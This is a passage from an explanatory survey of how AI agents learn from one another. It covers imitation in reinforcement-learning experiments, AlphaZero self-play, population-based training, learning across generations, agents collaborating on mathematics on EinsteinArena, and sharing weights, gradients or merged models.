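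$$\sum_{t}R_t\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)$$

Here a is the action that the novice took at step t in situation s, and R is the discounted reward it collected afterwards. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If the novice doesn't reach the goal, every R is zero, so the policy doesn't change. The expert's actions do not appear in the formula. A novice that reaches the goal by chance once in 10,000 episodes will, on average, watch 9,999 demonstrations before it gets any learning signal.

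Methods that estimate the value of each action have the same problem a little later. Their estimates start out random, and correcting them makes the network encode some of its observations. But without any reward, all the estimates shrink towards zero. If the expert then opens the door, the network's prediction and the update's target are both zero, so there is no error to learn from.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the novice something else to learn. Extra layers in its network predict the next observation from the current one and the novice's own action. Training reduces the average error of these predictions,

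$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|\,s_{t+1}-\hat{s}_{t+1}\right|$$

where ŝ is the predicted observation. An opening door produces an error until the network can predict it, so the demonstration changes the network even if the novice earns nothing. Other agents are part of the scene, so good predictions also require some idea of what they will do next. The policy uses most of the same network and can draw on whatever these predictions have taught it. The added loss does not reward copying, however. Whether the novice follows anyone still depends on its own reward.

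### The Goal Cycle experiment

The test took place on a 13-by-13 grid with obstacles and three goal tiles that looked alike. An agent received a reward of 1 for the first goal it entered and 1 for each later goal in the right order, but lost 1.5 for each wrong one. The tiles moved in every episode, and agents had to work out the order again. Each novice saw only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. It usually trained beside two experts, which pursued their own rewards and gained nothing by teaching it. Agents turned from red to blue as they collected rewards and went back to red after a mistake, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

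Novices that trained alone, even with the prediction loss, ended every run with a return of 1, because they entered one goal and stopped. Novices that trained beside experts without an added loss did the same. When novices had both the experts and the prediction loss, in most runs they outscored both the experts and behavioural cloning, which had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. In the other runs, they failed to learn the task at all.

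It is slightly uncertain how many runs with the prediction loss beat the experts. Ndousse and colleagues write that a majority did. A chart caption gives four out of five, but for a different loss, where the network only reconstructs the current observation. The caption is probably mislabeled, since they use the same label in the appendix for agents that predict the next observation. Either way, the sample is small. The reconstruction loss also helped, though less, so part of the benefit may come simply from representing the scene in more detail.

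The zero-reward argument doesn't fully explain why the other novices stopped at one goal, because the first goal always paid. The penalty probably explains the rest. After the first goal, one of the two remaining goals is right, so a random choice brings

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(-1.5)=-0.25$$

on average. An experienced agent would accept this loss, since a single guess reveals the order for the rest of the episode. A beginner that cannot yet use the information does better to stop, and once it has stopped, it has no chance to learn that following an expert would pay. Without the penalty, the same random choice brings an average of 0.5. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, novices learned to find the order for themselves and did not come to rely on the experts.

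The successful novices beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the goals, then following it once it had found the order. With two possible orders, even a perfect expert guesses wrong half the time and loses an average of 0.75 per episode to penalties that the novice avoids. This free riding works only while someone else continues to explore. It also works less well when the experts are less skilled. Novices that trained beside imperfect experts still did better than solo learners, but they beat the experts in only one run in five.

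Ndousse and colleagues then moved the novices, without further training, to three new environments, each with experts that could already handle it. One had four goals, one had four rooms, and one was a 19-by-19 maze with a single goal. The novices did much better than agents that had trained alone or by behavioural cloning. With four goals there are six possible orders instead of two, and the original experts made so many mistakes that their scores were strongly negative. The novices kept their advantage in the maze when two agents that moved at random joined the expert. They had mainly carried over the habit of following whoever seems to know the way, which would have been of little use in a maze without an expert.

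The paper also concludes that social learning lets agents discover skills they could not discover alone. This is true of the solo learners in the experiment, but the experts learned the task without copying, because the experimenters trained them with a small penalty first and then raised it. Copying was therefore one way to learn the task, and starting with an easier version was another. The experiment also did not compare equal amounts of training, since the novices' results leave out the training that produced the experts.

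### When ordinary learners do copy

A few years earlier, in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Borsa, Munos and colleagues had found that a standard algorithm with no added loss could learn to follow a teacher. Their learner moved through two rooms with a goal in one of the eight corners. The teacher always knew which corner and walked straight to it, while the learner earned a reward only by reaching the goal.

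If the learner could see the goal, the teacher's presence affected neither how fast it learned nor how well it did in the end. If it couldn't, learners with and without a teacher performed about equally at first, but then those with a teacher improved much further. In the largest training layout, which had four rooms, a learner that couldn't see the goal sometimes failed to find it without a teacher. With a teacher, it succeeded almost immediately after moving up from the smaller layouts. It had learned to get as close to the teacher as possible and follow it, which also worked in a nine-room layout it had never seen.

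In another version, the learner could see only its immediate surroundings and had to keep the teacher in view. In the larger layouts, the learner benefited from the teacher even when the goal was visible from nearby, because the teacher's route narrowed down where the goal might be.

Ndousse and colleagues say this differs from their own result because the teacher had information hidden from the learner, whereas the experts in Goal Cycle were only more skilled. The penalty for mistakes may matter too. The earlier learners lost only time by walking to the wrong corner, so they could often reach the goal by wandering. Sometimes they would have gone the teacher's way by chance, and the reward would then have reinforced following.

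Small penalties for mistakes are probably not enough to make learners start copying, however. *Learning Social Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, describes a simpler task in which agents looked for a goal outside their field of view. The experts had no hidden information there either, and ordinary learners gained nothing from their presence.

In one case, reinforcement learning cannot produce copying at all, as *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) shows in a short proof. The proof assumes that an agent sees everything that affects its reward, keeps a separate value estimate for every situation, and receives a reward that does not depend on what the expert does. The true value of each action is then the same wherever the expert is, so a policy gains nothing by taking the expert into account. In Everitt and colleagues'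 terms, the expert's behaviour is not material.

An expert can still be useful in such a setting. Keßler and colleagues' learners kept a table of values for a small grid, and their built-in copying rules helped them learn faster. But an agent isn't rewarded within an episode for learning faster. A developer who wants faster learning may have to build in copying too, or train the agent on many different tasks so that learning quickly helps it earn reward.

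### Losing the ability to act alone

A learner that starts to follow experts can forget how to do the task without them. Ndousse and colleagues saw this in one of their successful runs, where they regularly tested the novice alone. At first it could solve the three-goal task without experts. After about 500,000 episodes it came to depend on them, and its solo performance fell while its performance beside them kept rising. When no expert was present, it avoided exploring, a cautious choice given the penalty.

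The experimenters then took the agent as it was at about 500,000 episodes and continued its training with 75% of episodes alone and 25% beside experts. The resulting agent could still solve the task alone and followed experts when they were available. It also did better alone than agents that had always trained alone, although those had never got past the first goal. The evidence comes from a single run, and the agent still had its solo skill when the mixture began, so the result does not show whether the same mixture would restore a skill that an agent has already lost.

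Borsa and colleagues saw even greater dependence on the teacher. Without it, their learner went only to goals it could already see. Otherwise it waited in the starting room for the teacher to appear, although it had crossed the rooms many times. They fixed this by hiding the teacher at random, with a probability that rose in steps from 25% to 100% during training. By the end, the learner could find the goal alone.

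A similar problem appeared when Keßler and colleagues tuned their social learners in 2026. They searched for the settings that gave the highest reward during the ten episodes with an expert. When they included the learning rates, which control how much each experience changes an agent's estimates, the best values found were consistently very low. With these values, the agents learned little from their own experience and did badly after the expert left. To prevent this, the experimenters fixed the learning rates at values that worked for individual learners. Optimising an agent only for situations where help is available can suppress its own learning, even when the copying rule is built in.

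They also tested what happened when two of the rewards swapped places as the expert left. Learners that had copied actions and had no internal model of the grid again did worst. All learners with an internal model recovered, including those that had copied the expert's preferences, which were now partly outdated.

### Remembering a demonstration

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to watch a demonstration and then repeat it alone within the same episode. The agents' parameters stayed fixed during the test, so they had to store the demonstration in memory. The task was a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, with hills, obstacles and at least four goals. Agents lost 1 point for each wrong goal. They could go round the correct cycle in either direction, so a random order was right one time in three with four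 goals and one time in twelve with five. The expert demonstrators were scripted bots given the correct order from the start.

By removing one training condition at a time, the researchers identified five that mattered:

- Memory: without a network that carries information from one moment to the next, agents scored zero.
- An expert: agents that trained alone learned to avoid the goals altogether.
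- An attention loss: agents also had to predict where the expert was relative to themselves. Without this, they treated it as background noise and scored zero.
- Expert dropout: the expert disappeared and reappeared at random. If it was always present, agents learned to follow it but not to remember the route.
- A widening range of tasks: the worlds became larger, bumpier and more cluttered as the agents improved. This was necessary in complex worlds but not in simple ones.

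Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that agents can learn this skill purely from their own reward, given suitable training conditions. Nothing in the reward favoured copying, but the attention loss used the expert's exact position as its target during training. The developers had therefore already told the agents which part of their surroundings mattered. The agents did not need to be given that position in the tests.

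To measure copying, the experimenters compared an agent's score when the expert was present throughout, present for the first half, and absent:

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

CT stands for cultural transmission, and E is the expert's score. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but is helpless alone scores E when the expert stays and half of E when the expert leaves halfway, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route perfectly has a CT of 1, and one that doesn't use the expert at all has a CT of 0.

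In a simple world with four goals, CT rose to 0.75 as the agents learned to follow, and approached 1 as they learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while their scores continued to rise, because the agents had begun to find the right order by testing the goals themselves. They went on to complete the cycle more efficiently than the bot. Agents trained without an expert did not get this far, so copying can lead to individual learning as well as replace it. Solo skill declined in the run where the experts were always present, so expert dropout may explain the different result here.

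#### Testing recall

The main test of recall had ten trials of 900 steps each. An expert was present only in the first, and the goals and their order stayed the same throughout. Agents trained with expert dropout continued to score well for several trials after the expert left, although their training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. Those trained without dropout failed as soon as the expert left. The experimenters ran the test with both a scripted bot and a person's recorded movements as the expert.

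In games with six goals, one more than in training, the agents could still follow perfectly, but they recalled the route well only if it did not cross itself.

A further test checked whether the agents were using the demonstration. Since both directions of the cycle gave the same reward, an agent that found the order by itself would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. Across 1,000 trials, every cycle the agents completed was in the expert's direction.

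The agents copied bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. If the bot showed a wrong route, they repeated it after the bot had left, even though they lost points by doing so. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training only with nearly perfect experts. They suggest also training with unreliable experts and experts with other goals, so that agents learn when to trust a demonstrator.

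One member of the research team gave all the human demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agents would learn from people in general. The goals also stayed in place after the expert left, so the agents may have remembered a path through the landscape rather than the order of the goals. Moving the goals when the expert left, while keeping their order, would show which they had remembered. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) has since reported performance gains over successive generations of reinforcement learners that combine copying with their own discoveries.

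### Results in a larger world

An agent can mostly solve a navigation task by following an expert, but many tasks require a long chain of different skills. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested copying in a world like Minecraft, where agents gathered food and materials, built tools and fought off monsters. They earned 1 point for each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost a little when their health changed. A new agent trained for 100 million steps beside experts, either with ordinary reinforcement learning or with a version of the prediction loss from the Goal Cycle experiment.

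| What the new agent saw in training | Average achievements |
|---|---|
| No experts (they were present but invisible) | 15.4 |
| Experts throughout, ordinary learning | 14.4 |
| Experts throughout, with the added loss | 15.4 |
| (The experts themselves) | 15.8 |

CT was −0.06 with ordinary learning and −0.01 with the added loss, each with a margin of about 0.08. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods give agents little ability to learn from others in this world.

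The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the new agents did not combine the experts' skills with their own to reach a clearly higher score. Most of the successful novices in Goal Cycle did. Agents that never saw the experts already came within half an achievement of them, so an agent that copied well enough to match the experts would have had a CT of only about 0.03, which the experiment could not have distinguished from zero. A stronger test would use experts far ahead of what a new agent can learn alone, or compare scores early in training.

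Distance may also have prevented copying. The added loss can teach an agent about others only while they are in view, and agents in this world did not stay close to one another. When the experimenters rewarded agents for staying close, they learned to follow each other but earned fewer achievements, probably because they explored less and competed for the same resources. An agent has to stay near others before it can learn from them, but it has no reason to stay until it has learned something useful. In Goal Cycle, the small grid and the colour cues made this first step much easier. In Jha and colleagues' bandit, language-model agents could look at a peer's choice at any time, but access to useful information was not enough for them either.

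The agents did benefit from one another in a simpler way. When four of them learned together from scratch, more than 90% of the crafting tables they used had been built by another agent, compared with 75% if they had picked tables at random. They also reached difficult achievements, such as collecting coal, more often than an agent that trained alone. Using another agent's table saves the wood and time needed to make one, even if the agent using it never saw it being built.

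## Learning from one another without human knowledge

The experts in these experiments were programs, but developers had to train them or give them the answer first. Copying is harder to arrange when nobody has the answer yet, or when developers withhold it. There are three such situations, and a peer is useful for a different reason in each.

- People may not know the environment. Agents can then learn only from trials, and a peer's results save trials. Suppose ten agents are each looking for the one setting of a machine that works among 1,000. Separately, they need about 500 trials each, or 5,000 in total. If they divide up the settings and report what they find, about 500 trials are enough for all ten.
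- Developers may leave human data out on purpose. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes how AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, at first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. A computer can simulate a board game exactly and cheaply, so a peer's demonstration saves only computation that the agent could do itself. A peer may be more useful as an opponent.
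- The agents may already be better than any person. A peer of similar strength can still help if it makes different mistakes.

### How far one lineage can go

AlphaZero started without human data and ended up past human skill. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, and no other knowledge of the game. It learned as follows:

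1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates a probability p for each move and the expected result v.
2. A search uses these estimates to try out continuations, and returns improved move probabilities π.
3. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way and records the result z.
4. Training brings the network's estimates closer to the search's probabilities and the actual result, by reducing

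$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights.

The second term trains the network to imitate a demonstrator, much as in behavioural cloning, but the demonstrator is the same network aided by search. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero plays about 1,000 Elo points worse when it picks moves without searching. A gap that large would leave the weaker player with about 0.3% of the points in a match. As the network improves, the search that uses it improves too. An agent that can produce better demonstrations by searching for longer therefore has much less need to imitate a better peer.

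AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. During training, it rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings.

This took a great deal of parallel computing. To train AlphaZero on each game, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to play and 64 to train the network. But the experience from all the chips went to one learner, so there were no separate agents to copy one another. AlphaGo Zero had generated games with its best version so far, and replaced that version only when a newer one beat it by a sufficient margin. AlphaZero dropped this step and always used the latest network. The forum post's argument that cheap parallel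 hardware favours agents that imitate each other therefore doesn't hold for tasks like these.

However, AlphaZero is a counterexample only under favourable conditions. It knew the rules, so it could search ahead without making a real move, and every game ended in a clear result. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has neither advantage at first.

### Opponents as a source of new problems

Self-play can also keep giving a learner more to learn, which a fixed task cannot. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to put stones along the edge, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player who places white stones, the game becomes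 Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

Researchers can keep a lone agent learning by designing new environments, but this is slow. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty the "problem problem" and argue that interaction between agents can solve it. When one agent finds a better strategy, the other faces a new task, and its response creates a new task for the first. They call this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

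The players don't have to give up reward to explore. When an agent's old strategy stops working, pursuing reward leads it into situations it has not met before. This avoids the free riding that holds back exploration in a shared bandit, because an agent that waits for others to search will lose to them in the meantime. Cooperation can also create new problems. For example, a group that appoints guards to protect a shared resource then has to find someone to watch the guards.

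The main objection is that the sequence may repeat itself. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the fourth is the same as the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play relies on an assumption called transitivity. If u(i, j) is the average payoff to strategy i against strategy j, a game is transitive when

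$$u(i,j)>0\ \text{ and }\ u(j,k)>0\ \text{ imply }\ u(i,k)>0$$

In a transitive game, beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones. Cycles often arise in games where players move simultaneously or have hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess may be transitive, which would help explain why AlphaZero did well by training against only its latest version. It is less clear whether Go is transitive, since Leibo and colleagues cite evidence of cycles between versions of AlphaGo and another strong program.

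Leibo and colleagues raise this objection too. As a practical remedy, they propose training against a large and varied set of older versions, so that an agent cannot forget how to beat them. In rock-paper-scissors, an archive with one copy of each strategy gives every choice an average payoff of zero, so the agent has no reason to cycle through the strategies again, but it also has nothing new to discover. New problems will keep arising only in a game with many untried strategies.

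They propose that people escaped such cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory, because faithful copying preserves the innovations that rivalry produces and lets others build on them. This is a hypothesis about human evolution, not an experimental result.

### What peers add past human skill

Superhuman programs still have weaknesses. Zahavy and colleagues cite successful attacks on strong Go programs and chess puzzles that people can solve but leading programs cannot. They suspected that a single AlphaZero had settled on one good way of playing that failed in unusual positions, so they trained a team of players instead. The players shared one set of network weights, and an extra input specified which player the network was playing as.

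One player tried only to win. The others also received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player in the team. This reward fell to zero once they were different enough, so they could concentrate on winning, and it drew them closer again if they became too different.

The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero on all five test sets. Its best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Choosing among the players' moves raised the advantage to 50 Elo points, which is equivalent to scoring about 57% in a match. Different players specialised in different openings.

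None of this required the players to imitate one another. Their shared weights let them use common skills, while the extra reward encouraged them to behave differently. To solve a puzzle, the team also needed a way to tell which player's move was right. Counting a puzzle as solved whenever any player finds the answer measures what the players can solve collectively, but an agent facing a new position has no known answer to check their moves against.

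### Population-based training

Copying is more useful when individual training runs are unreliable. A run depends on settings such as the learning rate, and on whether the agent happens to find rewarding behaviour early on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, addressed both problems by training many networks at once and letting the weak ones copy the strong. In the version they favoured, it works like this:

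1. Each member of the population starts with random parameters and its own settings, and trains as usual.
2. After a fixed amount of training, the algorithm compares the member's recent performance with that of the others.
3. A member in the bottom 20% discards its own parameters and settings and copies those of a random member of the top 20%.
4. It then varies the copied settings, for instance by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and goes on training.

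At the end, the developer keeps the best member. For comparison, Jaderberg and colleagues trained the same number of agents for the same number of steps with random settings and no copying. The table shows the best agent's score as a percentage of human performance.

| Tasks | Agents | Independent runs | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels in a 3D world | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
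| 6 small StarCraft II tasks | 30 | 36% | 39% |

Both groups had the same amount of training, so the comparison roughly controls for the resources each used. The gain was small in StarCraft and also in machine translation, where the score on a standard measure of quality rose from 22.30 for a highly tuned baseline model to 22.65.

In a simple example from the paper, two learners each try to bring two numbers from 0.9 down to zero, and their score is 1.2 minus the sum of the numbers' squares. Each learner can reduce only one of the numbers, so neither can score above 0.39 alone. When the weaker learner regularly copies the stronger one's numbers and then slightly changes its own direction of search, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of this gain comes from the copying. In the 3D world, copying parameters alone helped somewhat, but copying and varying the settings as well helped more. If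 one agent found a reward by luck, its parameters soon spread to others, which could continue from there.

Like other rules for copying the best performer, the method can make a population lose its variety and get stuck. Populations of ten or fewer therefore gave less reliable and sometimes worse results, while populations of 20 to 40 were usually large enough. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that because population-based training favours whatever works best at the moment, it can also lower the learning rate too early and end up with a worse network. Good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for much of the training.

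A population can also supply its agents with opponents and teammates. In *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind reports human-level play in a team video game. The preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2018), describes a population in which each agent learned its own internal rewards from the screen and the game's points. The agents won more often than strong human players.

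In population-based training, the algorithm overwrites weak members without any choice on their part. It does this because the developer wants one good network at the end, so the incentive to copy is the developer's.

### Accumulation over generations

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, each generation of agents can watch the one before. It is free to use or ignore what it sees, and it is rewarded only for its own success. The experimenters tested whether several short lives in succession achieve more than one life of the same total length.

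They did this in two ways. In the first method, the agents' weights stay fixed and each generation learns only in memory, over several trials of the same task. An agent can always see its predecessor in the first trial, sees it less and less often after that, and is alone in the last trial. The next generation then watches the best agent repeat its final trial. In the second method, each generation is a new network trained from scratch, and the chance of seeing the previous generation falls from 100% to zero over the training run.

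The agents had three tasks:

- guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits;
- visit goals on a small grid in a hidden order, while seeing only the nine squares ahead;
- find a short route through several cities without seeing where all of them are.

Agents that learned in memory improved over the generations in all three tasks and did better than agents with a single long life. But several short lives don't provide more information than one long life. In the memory version of the digit task, each digit has three possible values and a mistake ends the trial. An agent with perfect memory makes one wrong guess per digit on average, so it learns about one new digit per trial, whether it continues its own work or a predecessor's. The long-lived agents must therefore have learned or remembered less well. In the route task, agents trained for a full-length life made no meaningful progress, so the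 reported comparison uses only agents trained for shorter lives.

The accumulating agents also had help from training beside an expert that could see the hidden answer, which the standard method behind the single-life agents does not include. The experimenters deliberately made this expert imperfect. In the digit task, agents that trained with a very accurate expert relied on it too much and later added little of their own, while those that trained with a very unreliable one never learned to use others' behaviour. The expert had to be more accurate in the grid task, probably because finding and following another agent is harder than reading its guesses.

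The version with new networks is better evidence, because its first generation had no expert to watch. In the digit task, agents that had watched a single earlier generation did better than a network trained for five times as long. In the grid task, successive generations did better than a single run of the same total length. In the route task, they surpassed a single run as long as five generations after only two, but then improved little.

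The experimenters think that the long-lived networks settled too early on what they had learned first. To test this, they reset the last two layers of a network during training, which helped even without predecessors. Combining resets with watching predecessors worked better than either did alone. Some of the benefit of generations therefore comes from starting afresh, but copying lets a new network do so without losing everything its predecessor found. The equal budget counts only the length of the succession, not the several members in each generation, so these results do not fully compare the methods at equal total computation.

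Agents can also accumulate knowledge through written advice. In *Language and Experience* (2025), simulated agents played each of ten games for two lives and then wrote advice for the next agent. Performance rose over ten generations in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though it occasionally fell in two games. The paper attributes some of these drops to a message that described only one of two workable strategies and steered later agents away from the other.

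### Building on peers' discoveries in mathematics

Language-model agents have recently made discoveries by building on each other's work. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe EinsteinArena, a website where agents work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a public leaderboard, a discussion board and a program that scores solutions. Any agent can download the best solutions so far. Between the site's launch in March 2026 and that May, agents set new records on 11 of the 15 problems.

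One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The previous record was 593. Agents tried to arrange 594 spheres and received a penalty for any overlap. Several made small improvements to an arrangement with a penalty of about 0.156, until one agent found a very different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from this arrangement and nearly eliminated the overlap by replacing the scoring formula with one that was easier to optimise. It then noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to simple integers, and rounded them to get an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the method, first to 600 spheres and then, with a new construction, to 604.

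Here the agents combined copying with individual search, much as in the models where agents improve what they copy. They competed for the top position, but could claim it only by submitting a solution that their rivals could then download. The platform's rules therefore determined whether agents shared their best results, though agents could still choose what to explain in discussions.

The effect of sharing is harder to judge because the records are improvements on earlier results, not on what the same agents would have found separately with the same resources. Some of the improvements are also tiny, such as a rise from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721 on one problem. On another problem, a separate system called SimpleTES later found a better solution than the one on EinsteinArena.

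Formal proofs are especially easy to build on, because a computer can check them. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform where agents split difficult theorems into smaller problems and add their proofs to a permanent library. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, agents produced long series of improvements only when they could reuse and extend what others had made. When they could pass on ideas only in messages, the series stayed short and fragmented. Some coding agents also keep archives of their earlier versions.

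All of these language-model projects draw on human knowledge. The models learned from human text, and the agents on EinsteinArena used known mathematical techniques and started from problems people had chosen. On Prove2Me, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), people focus on checking the main statements to be proved, while agents supply the supporting results. But no person or program had arranged 604 spheres before, so nobody could have shown the agents how to do it. For that step, they could learn only from their own search and one another's results.

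AlphaZero and the generational learners come closer to learning without human knowledge, but people still wrote their rules and rewards. An agent in an unfamiliar environment might not have a reliable score. Even on EinsteinArena, people had to keep correcting the scoring programs. The program for the sphere problem initially lacked the numerical precision to tell a valid arrangement from one with a tiny overlap, so an agent that copied the top solution could have copied an invalid arrangement.

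## Copying software directly instead of imitating behaviour

The agents on EinsteinArena could download the best solutions as files, so they never had to watch one another work. The commenter who questioned the forum post applied this idea to whole programs. If AIs can copy software directly, imitation looks like a workaround for creatures that cannot copy one another's brains.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has probably made the strongest case for direct copying, although he was comparing machines with people. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning*, he describes copies of one neural network that look at different data. Each copy works out how its weights (the network's parameters) should change. The copies share these changes and all update in the same way, so they stay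 identical. Hinton says that with a trillion weights, each exchange passes on about a trillion bits. A sentence passes on perhaps 100 bits, and people manage about ten bits a second if they are lucky. He concludes that such networks are billions of times better than people at sharing information. The abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol gives the figure as millions.

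In another interview (transcribed by Singju Post, 2025), Hinton explains that people can't do the same because every brain is wired differently. A list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be of no use to anyone else.

He expects the advantage to grow as agents start to act in the real world. A computer can run through stored images as fast as its hardware allows, but an agent that has to wait for a person's reply cannot speed up its experience. A thousand copies of that agent, however, can gather a thousand hours of experience in an hour and then pool it.

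### Bits sent and bits learned

Software agents can send text much faster than people can talk. At 100 bits per sentence, a skill file of 100 sentences holds 10,000 bits, which a computer can send almost instantly. A set of weight changes is still far larger, at a trillion bits, though much of it may be redundant.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest change that still improves a network. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters, to solve maths word problems. Their method changes each weight matrix W only through a few trainable numbers v:

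$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here U, Σ and V come from W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training just 13 numbers for the whole network with reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, about as much as two of Hinton's sentences. Anyone with the original model and the same random matrices could rebuild the improved model from those 13 numbers.

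Such a small number of bits can be enough because rewards contain little information. Morris and colleagues ran the model through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, and marked each attempt right or wrong. The marks contain at most 90,000 bits in total. A full set of weight changes for the model takes about 120 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, over a million times as many.

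The tiny update probably also worked because the model already had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training, and models from Meta's Llama family needed more parameters. A skill the original model lacks would presumably require a much larger file.

When the model trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, an update of 13 numbers brought it to only 83%, and an update of 120 numbers brought it to 84%. Matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so a learner has to absorb the irrelevant ones too.

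### What each channel needs and loses

| Channel | What the receiver needs | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying parameters | The same architecture and access to the file | Whatever the receiver had learned in its own parameters |
| Averaging gradients | Identical weights and frequent contact | Differences between the agents |
| Merging fine-tuned models | The same starting model | Parts of skills that need conflicting weight changes |
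| Distillation | The demonstrator's answers to suitable prompts | Behaviour that the prompts do not bring out |
| Recorded experience | Compatible observations and actions | Nothing on record, but the log omits whatever the recorder never tried |
| Written memory | The ability to read and follow the text | Whatever the writer left out or could not put into words |

#### Copying parameters

The receiver overwrites its own parameters with the demonstrator's. Weak members of a population catch up this way in population-based training. This copying needs no further learning, but the receiver can lose skills the demonstrator lacks. If an agent that books travel overwrites itself with one that debugs code, the operator has two agents that debug code and has lost the one that booked travel.

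A common way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Training leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and puts everything new into two thin matrices, A and B:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r sets how thin an adapter's two matrices are, and α scales the change they make to a layer's weights. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 64,000. Agents built on the same model can exchange adapters and load whichever one a task requires, so each can borrow a skill without losing its own.

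#### Averaging gradients

The copies Hinton describes combine what they learn as they learn it. Suppose N copies have the same weights θ and each has its own batch of experience.

1. Each copy calculates a gradient g, the direction in which its weights should change to reduce its errors.
2. The copies send one another their gradients and take the average.
3. Every copy makes the same update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i$$

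where η sets the size of the step. If the batches are equally large, the result is exactly what one learner would have got from all the experience together. Averaging the weights after one such step gives the same result, which is why Hinton can describe the process either way.

The copies have to repeat the exchange at every update. At 16 bits per weight, the changes to a trillion weights fill two terabytes, which take nearly three minutes to send over a link of 100 billion bits per second. Copies that train separately for longer between exchanges send less data, but averaging them then only approximates joint training, and the approximation gets worse as the copies diverge.

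#### Merging models that have already diverged

Operators often have several versions of one model that developers have trained further for different purposes. Merging tries to combine them without any new training. The simplest method, Task Arithmetic, subtracts the starting weights from each version and adds the differences back together:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_0+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i\,(W_i-W_0)$$

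where λ and the α's set how strongly each difference counts. Suppose a particular weight starts at 2.0. Training on code raises it to 2.6, and training on medical questions lowers it to 1.5. The merged value is 2.1 if both differences count in full. If each skill depended on its own change, the merged model has lost most of both. A more elaborate method, TIES-Merging, discards small changes and then keeps only those that go in the prevailing direction for each weight.

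Merging is much harder if the models started from different weights. One network might have a unit that responds to doors followed by one that responds to keys, while another has them in the opposite order. The two networks can behave identically, yet averaging them position by position gives two units that each respond partly to doors and partly to keys. Someone would first have to work out which units correspond before averaging them.

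In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested whether merging produces better models. For each of four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected twelve publicly available versions, some with overlapping or conflicting aims. They merged two to twelve versions at a time, usually trying 15 random selections of each size, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only Task Arithmetic reliably improved performance, and the average gain was generally below 1%. TIES-Merging stayed close to the original model.

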